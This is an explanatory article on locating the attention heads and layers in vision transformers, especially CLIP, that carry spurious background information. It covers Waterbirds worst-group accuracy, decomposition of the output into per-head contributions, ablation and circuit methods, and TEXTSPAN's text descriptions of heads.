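# Finding the attention heads and layers in vision transformers that carry spurious and class-relevant information

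## Vision transformers, misleading cues and how reliance on them is measured

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Like any image classifier, it can label an image correctly by relying on a misleading cue. A network that labels a photograph "waterbird" may be responding to the bird, to the lake behind it, or to both. Researchers cannot tell which from its accuracy on ordinary photographs, because most photographs of waterbirds also show water. However, a vision transformer builds its output by adding up vectors from its layers and, within each layer, from its attention heads, which are small units that run side by side and gather information from different places in the image. Researchers can therefore examine how far each layer or head pushes the total towards the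 correct class and how far towards the misleading cue.

### One image through the network

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer design. The network cuts an image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, for example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed width (1,024 numbers in the "Large" model). To each vector the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch was in the image.

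The model adds one more vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. This token does not correspond to any patch. It starts out the same for every image, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block moves information between positions, and an MLP block (a small two-layer network, short for multilayer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vectors it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

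$$\hat{z}^{\,l} = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z^{\,l-1})) + z^{\,l-1}, \qquad z^{\,l} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{z}^{\,l})) + \hat{z}^{\,l}$$

Here $z^{\,l}$ is the set of vectors after layer $l$, MSA is the multi-head self-attention block, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a block. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) call the running total the residual stream, following earlier work on language models. Whatever a block adds to the stream stays there unless a later block cancels it.

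Inside an attention block, several heads work in parallel. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at every position, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head output} = AV$$

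The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, each of length $D_h$, which is 64 in the Large model. Another matrix maps the result back to full width, and the block adds it to the residual stream. If a head gives most of its weight at the class token's position to patches of open water, it will carry information about water into the vector that summarises the image, whatever bird is in the foreground.

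The Base model has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in total), the Large model 24 layers of 16 (384), and the Huge model 32 layers of 16 (512). Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head draws information, and found that even in the lowest layers some heads draw on most of the image while others stay close to neighbouring patches. Papers write layer 23, head 4 as L23H4. The papers on CLIP, a model described below, count both layers and heads from zero, so layer 23 is the last layer of a Large model. A name such as ViT-L/14 means a Large vision transformer with 14-pixel patches.

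### From the final vector to a class

After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token's vector, normalised once more. Call it $y$. In a network that engineers have fine-tuned on labelled images, a single linear layer holds one learned vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, and the score for that class is

$$s_c = w_c \cdot y + b_c$$

where $b_c$ is a learned constant. These scores are the logits, and the model answers with the class whose logit is highest. A classifier of this kind can choose only among the classes for which it had labelled examples.

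CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) removes that restriction. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network ends in a linear projection into a shared space, so images and texts become vectors of the same length. Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own text and lowers it for the roughly one billion mismatched combinations.

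To classify an image, the user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and passes the sentences through the text network. The logit for a class is then the cosine similarity between the image vector and that sentence's vector, up to a scale factor that leaves the ranking unchanged:

$$s_c = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t_c)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert \, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(t_c)\rVert}$$

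The text vectors replace the learned $w_c$ above, so the text network in effect generates a new linear classifier for any list of classes. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no further training on the task. The best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network (an older design) trained on those labels. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by using the template instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Scores for the same CLIP model can therefore differ somewhat between papers, depending on the templates used.

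### Spurious attributes and the Waterbirds test

A spurious attribute is a feature that often occurs with a class in the data but does not define it. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, give the example of baby pacifiers in ImageNet, which mostly appear alongside a baby. The accuracy of a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 fell by more than 60 percentage points on pacifiers when no baby was present. Such a drop does not by itself prove that an attribute is spurious. The same model might do worse on taxis that are not yellow, but yellow is arguably part of what defines a taxi in some cities. Someone has to judge whether the attribute is part of the class, and Yang and colleagues leave that to a domain expert.

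Measuring reliance on a cue requires images in which the cue and the class disagree, and ordinary collections contain few of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore made some for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with a standard set of bird photographs that includes an exact outline of each bird, and sorted the species into waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes) and landbirds (all other species). They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has become the usual test for reliance on background.

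Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. In the matching groups, landbirds appear on land and waterbirds on water. In the conflicting groups, the backgrounds are swapped, so they point to the wrong class. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues placed half the birds of each class on each background so that even the rare combinations had enough images for a stable estimate.

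Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst. It is reported because average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on the background. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 are conflicting, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images drawn in those proportions but wrong on every conflicting one, giving it a worst-group accuracy of zero. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had fitted its training images perfectly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the errors came from a failure to generalize to new images.

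CLIP never trains on Waterbirds in the zero-shot setting, so the dataset's lopsided training set cannot cause any reliance it shows. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) chose the test datasets in *Debiasing CLIP* because the bias is already in the model before anyone tunes it. The table gives results from 2023 for two early CLIP models. Gandelsman and colleagues measured the ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation trained on the public LAION-2B collection. Yang and colleagues measured OpenAI's own ViT-L/14, in the version for 336-pixel images. Both models are now historical, and their scores do not indicate how current systems perform.

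| Group | Training images in Waterbirds | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 px), accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 47.7% | 90.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.1% | 55.6% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 66.2% | 34.0% |

The OpenCLIP figures show the typical pattern of reliance on background. The model classifies both kinds of bird with over 90% accuracy on their expected backgrounds, but when the background changes, accuracy falls by 47 percentage points for landbirds and 27 for waterbirds. Its accuracy on landbirds over water is slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

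The results for OpenAI's model are harder to interpret because it leaned towards "landbird" whatever the background. It correctly classified only 55.6% of waterbirds on water and 34.0% of waterbirds on land, its worst group. Changing the background lowered its accuracy by about 22 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy thus mixes reliance on the cue with a general preference for one class. The drop within a class when only the background changes is a cleaner sign of reliance. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) report this drop in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* for a CLIP model they trained on 12 million captioned images. It was 32 points for waterbirds and 33 for landbirds, though their test was unusual in offering "background" as a third category.

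Gaps between average and worst-group accuracy are comparable across papers only if the average is computed the same way, and researchers use two methods. Sagawa and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives the conflicting groups only 5% of the total. Gandelsman and colleagues report the proportion of correct answers on the balanced test set, which is 73.1% for the OpenCLIP model, 25 points above its worst-group accuracy. With the training-set weights, the same four group scores would average about 92%, and the gap would be about 45 points.

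### Switching a part off

Many methods for finding the responsible parts depend on ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what changes. In mean ablation, the experimenter replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps what the component adds to every image but removes anything specific to the current one. If accuracy falls, the image-specific part of the output helped the model classify images correctly.

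Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. This also removes the constant part, which the rest of the network may depend on, so accuracy can fall from losing that constant as well as from losing information about the image. The choice of method does not always matter. Yeo and colleagues tried both on the heads they removed from CLIP and found no difference.

### Reasons for locating the responsible parts

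A model that relies on backgrounds can be retrained on better data or with a better objective. Sagawa and colleagues changed the objective using group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. Together with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network from fitting its training images perfectly, it raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%. But the method requires a background label for every training image, and at CLIP's scale the computation alone is a serious obstacle. Radford and colleagues needed 12 days on 256 graphics processors to train their largest vision transformer. As Yang and colleagues point out, many organisations that adopt such a model lack such hardware, and the harmful correlations vary so much between applications that nobody could list them all before training.

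Yang and colleagues also showed that CLIP can be fine-tuned with little compute by training only the final projections and leaving both networks unchanged. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, ordinary fine-tuning of the projections on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 34.0% to 89.7%, and average accuracy rose too. With the ResNet-50 version, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 77.1%, but the average fell from 90.8% to 81.3%. Fine-tuning the projections is therefore an alternative to both full retraining and editing individual heads when there are labelled images for the task and some background labels for deciding when to stop training. The case for locating heads is stronger where such labels are scarce, or where the aim is to understand the error as well as reduce it.

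The most familiar tool for understanding a model's output is the heatmap, an overlay that colours the pixels that mattered most to it. Yang and colleagues used a popular method, GradCAM, and found Waterbirds images on which the region highlighted for the original CLIP models missed the bird altogether. Such heatmaps are good evidence of a problem, and they can reveal one that accuracy hides. Some of their models still had heatmaps centred on the background after group DRO had raised worst-group accuracy. But heatmaps cannot show the effect of properties that have no particular location, such as an object's size or shape, as Gandelsman and colleagues note. They also describe only the input. If a heatmap highlights the lake, then the lake affected the answer, but any of the 384 heads in a Large model might have carried that information into the class token, and anyone who wants to edit the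 network has to know which of them did.

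## Dividing the output among layers and heads

A vision transformer's final image vector is a sum of contributions from its layers and heads. The logit for a class depends linearly on that vector, so each layer and each head has an exact share of the logit. Gandelsman and colleagues worked out these shares for CLIP, and Yeo and colleagues later used the same formula to look for heads that carry information about background and gender.

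### From a running total to a list of contributions

Each layer adds two updates to the residual stream. Write $a^l$ for what the attention block of layer $l$ adds at the class token's position, and $m^l$ for what the MLP block adds there. Starting from the class token's initial vector $z^0$, the first two layers give

$$z^1 = z^0 + a^1 + m^1, \qquad z^2 = z^1 + a^2 + m^2 = z^0 + a^1 + m^1 + a^2 + m^2$$

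and so on up to the last layer, $L$. CLIP then multiplies the total by a projection matrix $P$ to reach the space it shares with text. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding afterwards, so the image vector splits in the same way:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m^l$$

A Large model has 24 layers and therefore 49 terms. The first is the same for every image. Each of the others is the direct contribution of one block. (These formulas count layers from 1, whereas head names such as L23H4 count from zero.)

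The attention terms split further. At the class token's position, the block lays the outputs of its heads (weighted averages of value vectors) end to end and multiplies the result by one output matrix, which amounts to giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results. The head's value matrix and its slice of the output matrix can then be merged into a single matrix $W^{l,h}$, so that each head adds one vector $x_i^{l,h}$ for each position:

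$$x_i^{l,h} = W^{l,h}\left(\alpha_i^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}\right), \qquad a^l = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=0}^{N} x_i^{l,h}$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $N$ is the number of patches, and $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to position $i$ when it updates the class token, which is at position 0. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, ViT-L/14 has 257 positions, so its 24 layers of 16 heads produce 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 vectors. Summing these over positions gives one vector per head, $c^{l,h}$. Summing them over layers and heads instead gives one vector per position, which can be drawn as a heatmap.

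The split is exact for any one image, but it takes the attention weights as given. It shows what a head added to the output and from which positions, and doesn't explain why the head attended to them. Earlier layers also move information between positions, so the vector at position $i$ in a late layer may hold information from parts of the photograph outside patch $i$. For example, a vector at the position of a sky patch may hold information about the bird.

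### Layer normalisation

CLIP normalises the class token's vector before projecting it, and normalisation is not linear. For a vector $x$ it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma * \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta = A * x - B, \qquad A = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \quad B = \frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $*$ multiplies entry by entry. The difficulty is that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the complete sum, so nobody can normalise one head's share by itself.

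Gandelsman and colleagues get round this by running the network on the image first and recording $\mu$ and $\sigma$. With those two numbers fixed, $A$ and $B$ are constants and the operation is linear. They fold $A$ into the projection matrix and divide $B$ equally among the $n$ attention terms:

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\left(A * x_i^{l,h} - \frac{B}{n}\right)$$

The terms still add up to the true image vector. Dividing $B$ equally is a convention, since any other division would preserve the total. Every head gets the same share, so the division does not affect how heads rank within one image, although it could flip the sign of a score close to zero. Fixing $\sigma$ matters more, because a head that writes a very large vector can raise $\sigma$ and so shrink the other heads' contributions, and the method does not attribute that effect to the head responsible.

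Every block also normalises its input, so a head receives $\mathrm{LN}^l(z_i^{l-1})$ rather than $z_i^{l-1}$. This changes the formula for $x_i^{l,h}$ accordingly but does not change the sum over layers, because that sum uses only each block's output.

### One number for each head

A head's vector $c^{l,h}$ lies in the same space as the text vectors. Its inner product with the text vector $t_y$ of a class $y$ is therefore the part of that class's logit that the head supplies directly. This is a version of the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020 and which passes an intermediate state straight to the model's output layer. Yeo and colleagues apply it to each head for two classes and subtract:

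$$V^{l,h}_{(y)} = \langle c^{l,h}, t_y\rangle - \langle c^{l,h}, t_{\bar y}\rangle = \langle c^{l,h},\, t_y - t_{\bar y}\rangle$$

Here $\bar y$ is the other class when there are two, and the second most probable class when there are more. A positive score means that the head pushes the prediction towards $y$ and away from $\bar y$. In a network with an ordinary linear classifier, $w_y - w_{\bar y}$ replaces the difference between text vectors, and the difference between the two classes' bias terms is not attributed to any head.

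A made-up network shows how the scores add up. It has two heads, one MLP, a starting vector of zero and a shared two-dimensional space. The text vector for "waterbird" is (0.8, 0.6) and the one for "landbird" is (0.6, 0.8). The image shows a waterbird on land.

| Component | Vector it adds | Share of "waterbird" logit | Share of "landbird" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A (follows the bird) | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
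| Head B (follows the background) | (1, 4) | 3.2 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| MLP | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| Total | (6, 6.5) | 8.7 | 8.8 | −0.1 |

The model incorrectly predicts "landbird", by a margin of 0.1, because of head B. Head B adds more to the "waterbird" logit than any other component does, but it adds even more to the "landbird" logit. The "waterbird" column alone is therefore misleading, since only the difference between the logits determines the predicted class. Suppose head B's average output over many images is (2, 3). Its average difference is then −0.2, so mean ablation changes the total from −0.1 to +0.3, and the model classifies the bird correctly.

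CLIP also divides each logit by the length of the image vector, about 8.85 here, which turns 8.7 and 8.8 into cosine similarities of 0.984 and 0.995. The divisor is the same for every class of a given image, so leaving it out changes neither the predicted class nor the order of the heads. It matters when researchers average raw scores over many images, because images with longer vectors then have more weight in the average.

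Yeo and colleagues avoid that problem by finding the head with the largest difference for each image, then reporting the share of images on which each head ranks first. This yields a short list, since most of the 384 heads in a Large model never rank first. However, a head that came a close second on every image would score zero.

### Which layers write the answer

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms of the sum matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images (mean-ablation) and measuring the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of three OpenCLIP models. They changed only the direct contributions to the final sum, so every later layer still received the original outputs.

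| Model | Unchanged | All MLPs averaged | What heads read from the class token averaged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Replacing all the MLP terms with their averages at once lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across images, so the MLPs may still add large vectors, but the part that varies from image to image does little directly to separate the classes. Gandelsman and colleagues then averaged progressively more of the attention blocks, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until only the last four blocks were left, then fell steeply. In the Large model, those four blocks hold 64 of the 384 heads, and the researchers confined the rest of their analysis to them.

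In the fourth column, everything the heads read from the class token (position 0) is replaced with its average across images, which lowers accuracy by about one point in each model. Late heads could in principle pass on what earlier layers had written to the class token, but this small drop shows that nearly all the image-specific information they collect comes from the patch positions. CLIP therefore assembles its summary of the image only near the end.

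### Decomposing other kinds of vision transformer

The derivation above fits the standard design, and each variant needs its own algebra. Swin, a later architecture, restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer, and it merges neighbouring patches. MaxViT combines attention within blocks, attention across a sparse grid and convolutions. Some models average all positions at the end instead of using a class token. In these variants, the program often doesn't compute a head's contribution explicitly.

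Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, automated the work with an algorithm called REPDECOMPOSE. When a neural network processes an image, the software can keep a computation graph, a record of every operation and its inputs. REPDECOMPOSE starts from the final vector and walks backwards through this graph. What it does at each step depends on the operation it meets:

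- At an addition, it decomposes both inputs and puts the two lists of pieces together.
- At a linear operation such as a matrix multiplication, pooling or patch merging, it decomposes the input, applies the operation to every piece, and divides any added constant equally among them.
- Where an operation collapses a dimension, for example by summing over positions, it returns one piece for each element of that dimension.
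- At a non-linear operation, it stops and returns the vector as a single piece.

In an ordinary transformer layer, the walk first passes the final normalisation, which is made linear by using the recorded mean and standard deviation, as in CLIP. It then splits into two branches at an addition. On the MLP branch, it passes the second linear map and stops at the non-linear function before it, so the whole MLP counts as one piece. On the attention branch, it passes the output matrix and reaches the point where the heads are joined. Joining vectors end to end is the same as padding each with zeros and adding them, so this step gives one piece per head. The next step, which multiplies the values by the attention weights, gives one piece per position. The algorithm does not split the attention weights themselves, because they come from a softmax, which is non-linear.

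The values are linear in the block's input, so unless stopped, the procedure would continue through them into earlier layers and return terms for one component acting through another. The number of these terms grows very quickly, so Balasubramanian and colleagues cut the graph at the input of each block and keep only direct contributions. For Base-size models, they separate 65 components, which matches 12 heads and one MLP in each of the last five layers, and combine everything earlier into a single vector. They separate 134 components for Swin and 156 for MaxViT, whose convolutional blocks they leave whole. Most of these models have no text encoder, so describing their heads in words also requires mapping them into CLIP's space.

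The same team then compared six models by averaging out the contributions of whole layers, from last to first. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained on ImageNet with labels, and DINO on ImageNet without labels. DINOv2 was trained without labels on a different collection, LVD-142M, and CLIP on image-text pairs from LAION-2B. The ImageNet accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 dropped quickly to zero once the last few layers were averaged out. The accuracy of the four models trained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were averaged out. MaxViT lost very little accuracy when its last four layers were averaged out.

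Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet leads a model to store useful features redundantly across layers. Depth cannot explain the contrast between CLIP and DeiT, since both are Base models with 12 layers, and neither can labels, since DINO was trained without them. But the six models differ in data, objective and architecture all at once, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for any one cause. In a model like DeiT, information about the background may reach the output from many layers, and averaging out one or two heads may leave most of it in place. In CLIP, searching only the last few layers covers most of the components' direct contributions to the output.

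### What direct contributions leave out

Suppose a head in layer 5 recognises water and writes that information at the positions of the patches that show a lake. In layer 23, another head reads those positions and adds "water" to the class token. The late head receives a large score and the early one receives exactly zero, because the sum for the output includes only what each block writes at the class token's position. Information written elsewhere reaches the output only if a later head moves it to the class token. The late heads in CLIP collect almost everything from patch positions, so direct scores miss most of the network's work.

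A low score therefore means that a head does not itself write to the output along the class direction, but other heads that do may depend on it. Gandelsman and colleagues and Balasubramanian and colleagues both state this limitation and leave indirect effects to later research. The limitation matters less for keeping "water" out of the final vector, since one can intervene at the late head that writes it there. Finding out where the network detects water, or whether several late heads rely on the same early source, requires a different measurement.

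### Measuring the indirect routes

One option is to extend the algebra by a step. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, did this for neurons, the individual units inside an MLP block. A neuron $n$ in layer $l$ adds its own fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ at every position $i$, multiplied by its activation $p_i^{l,n}$ there. Later heads pick up that vector in proportion to their attention weights. Adding up over all later heads gives the neuron's second-order effect:

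$$\phi_n^l = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i} \left(\alpha_i^{l',h}\, p_i^{l,n}\right)\left(P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\right)$$

The first bracket depends on the image, and the second is the same for all images. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, averaging out these effects did the most damage in MLP layers 8 to 10, just before or among the attention blocks with large direct contributions (9 to 11). Ranking layers by direct score would have missed these MLP layers. In a ViT-L/14, the damage was smaller and spread over more layers. The same algebra would apply to an early attention head, which also adds a vector at each position, but the experiments cover only neurons. The formula also includes only what a neuron adds to the values that later heads carry, and omits how the neuron changes the queries and keys that determine where those heads attend.

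The other option is to change a component while the network is running and let all later layers respond. This measures the total effect, direct and indirect together, which the neuron study calls the indirect effect. A small total effect can mean either that a component does little or that other components can compensate for it. When Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the second-order effects of layer 9 in the ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they averaged the same neurons' activations inside the running network, accuracy fell only to 52.3%, although this intervention blocks more routes. They attribute the difference to self-repair, a behaviour known from language models, in which later components make up for a missing one.

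In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the total effect of each of the 144 heads in a Base-size CLIP model trained on Chinese captions. They suppressed one head at a time by multiplying its attention weights on image patches by 0.1 and rescaling, which shifts the head's attention to the class token. They were looking for harmful heads, whose suppression improves the retrieval of images from captions. The five most harmful were all in layers 9 to 11, the last three, and suppressing any one of them raised average recall from 79.9% to between 80.7% and 81.1%. This agrees with the direct scores, in which late heads dominate. It is weak evidence about early heads, though, because a head that much of the network depends on would never appear in a list of heads that are better removed.

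Activation patching works in the opposite direction, by restoring a component instead of removing it. The experimenter runs the network on a clean image and on a corrupted copy, then runs the copy again with one internal state replaced by its clean version. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied this to CLIP's image encoder, one layer and one position at a time, with random noise as the corruption. Their score is the share of the lost image-text similarity $s$ that the clean state brings back:

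$$\Gamma_{l,t} = \frac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Across 100 samples, this score had almost no correlation (0.062) with how much the position's patch overlapped the object named in the text. In one image, a single position restored 72% of the similarity although its overlap score was only 0.049. That patch may still lie entirely inside the object, because the overlap score divides the shared area by the combined area of patch and object, which gives a small patch inside a large object a score close to zero. But other influential positions had no overlap at all, as expected if the network moves information about an object to positions outside it. The study does not separate heads, so it cannot identify which heads moved the information.

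In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full account of the routes. Their method, Vi-CD, treats heads and MLPs as nodes in a network and tests the connections between them. For each class, they pair photographs of the object with corrupted copies in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. For one connection at a time, they give the receiving component the output that the sender produced on the corrupted copy. If this barely lowers the logit of the correct class, they remove the connection permanently. The remaining connections form a circuit, which can include an early head whose only role is to supply input to a later one.

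On a Base model trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified images of their own class almost perfectly. A faster method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. The test uses only images of the target class, so a circuit that gives the same answer for other objects can still score well. Repeating the search for one class on different photographs produced different circuits, which shared 60 to 80% of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as real redundancy in the network, with several overlapping routes able to do the same job. The method takes a lot of computing time because it has to test every connection at least once.

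Vi-CD also provides evidence that early layers, which direct scores would give almost no weight, matter for misleading cues. In OpenCLIP, Żukowska and colleagues traced the connections through which words pasted onto a picture change the model's answer. When they intervened only on connections into the earlier layers, the pasted words changed the answer less often. Random circuits of the same size did not show this pattern.

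The choice of corrupted image determines which connections such a search can find. For the class circuits, the clean and corrupted images have the same background, so connections that carry only background information make no difference and the search drops them. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, because they wanted circuits for the object itself. To trace how the lake in a Waterbirds photograph affects the model's answer, an experimenter would have to keep the bird and replace the background.

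## Naming what a head contributes with text

The class scores described so far measure how much a head pushes the answer towards one class, but not what the head responds to in the image. A head that pushes the answer towards "landbird" could be responding to the shape of the beak or the forest behind the bird. In CLIP, each head's contribution lies in the same space as text, so researchers can search for sentences that describe it. If most of the sentences for a head concern places, they infer that it carries information about the background and treat it as a possible source of spurious information.

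### TEXTSPAN

Gandelsman and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called TEXTSPAN. They collect one head's contributions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ over $K$ images and look for a small set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ that accounts for most of the differences between them:

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \right\rVert^2$$

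Here $c_{\text{avg}}$ is the head's average contribution, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the directions of the chosen sentences. Principal component analysis (PCA) solves a similar problem exactly, because it may choose any directions at all. TEXTSPAN has to choose from a fixed pool of sentences, and no formula gives the best set, so it picks them one at a time:

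1. Stack the $K$ contributions as the rows of a matrix $C$ and the text vectors of all candidate sentences as the rows of a matrix $R$. Project the rows of $R$ onto the space that the head's contributions span, which discards any part of a sentence that the head never writes.
2. Compute $D = RC^{\top}$, the inner product of every sentence with every contribution.
3. Find the row of $D$ that varies most across the images, and add its sentence to the list.
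4. Subtract from every row of $C$ and every row of $R$ the part that lies along the chosen direction.
5. Return to step 2 until the list has $m$ sentences.

Without the subtraction in step 4, the list would fill up with near-synonyms of its first entry. Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool holds "desert" at (1, 0), "red desert" at (0.9, 0.44) and "red" at (0, 1). The variances in the first round are 9.0, 7.5 and 1.0, so TEXTSPAN picks "desert". The subtraction leaves (0, 1) or (0, −1) for each image and shrinks "red desert" to (0, 0.44), so the variances in the second round are 0, 0.2 and 1.0. TEXTSPAN therefore picks "red" second, although "red desert" was the runner-up in the first round.

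Because the criterion is variance, if the head adds the same vector to every image, that vector gets no description, however large it is. Variance also ignores sign, so a sentence can come first on the list because the head's contributions point away from it on many images.

### What the lists contain

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TEXTSPAN on the 64 heads in the last four layers of the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. These are some of the top descriptions:

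| Head | Examples from its top five descriptions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| L21H11 | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" | Geolocation |
| L22H2 | "Urban subway station", "Cozy home interior" | Type of place |
| L22H11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" | Colour |
| L22H1 | "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" | Shape |
| L23H10 | "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" | Counting |
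| L21H4 | "An image with dogs", "A photo with the letter R", "Ancient castle walls" | None apparent |

The images that best match a head's top sentence generally show what the sentence describes. Heatmaps for single heads also agree with the descriptions. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest description in L22H13, another geolocation head, was of a photo taken in Paris, and the heatmap highlighted the patches that show the tower.

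A head's role can also be checked without starting from text. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) ran the same model on 14 datasets and compared the principal components of each head's output with those on ImageNet. Only a few of the late heads stood out for each dataset. The counting head L23H10 stood out on two collections of digit images, and L22H7, whose sentences are about the seasons, stood out on satellite images and other scenery. The colour head L22H11 behaved very differently on a set of greyscale sketches than on ImageNet's photographs.

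### How much of the output the sentences keep

To test whether the lists cover what CLIP needs for classification, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto the directions of its 60 sentences. They replaced every other term in the sum with its average. The model still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Some of this loss comes from the averaging.

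The result is weaker evidence about meaning than it may seem. A contribution has 768 numbers, but the head builds it from a vector of only 64 numbers, so its outputs can vary in at most about 64 directions. Sixty reasonably different directions of any kind would cover most of that space. Comparing pools of candidates is more informative. At every list length from 10 to 60, the sentences Gandelsman and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT preserved more accuracy than an equal number of common English words or random vectors.

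The few sentences that people read also don't account for everything the head does. Basile and colleagues found that in the late layers of several Large models, the first principal component explains only about 10% of a head's variance on average. No single sentence can explain more variance than that component does, so the top five together explain at most about half.

### Turning a list into a role

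TEXTSPAN returns a list of sentences, and someone has to decide what they have in common. Yeo and colleagues object that this takes a lot of manual work and is often inconclusive. Gandelsman and colleagues report that many heads have no single role, and suggest three possible reasons: the head may not follow any coherent property, the pool may lack sentences that describe the property, or several heads may have a clear role only together.

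Basile and colleagues used the same pool of sentences to describe only the first principal component of each head. For some heads, such as the letter head L22H8, this gave almost the same sentences as TEXTSPAN did for the whole head. For others the two lists differed substantially, which suggests that the head's role is spread over several components. Basile and colleagues also showed that TEXTSPAN is nearly identical to Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, an established signal-processing method for approximating many signals with a few entries from a fixed dictionary.

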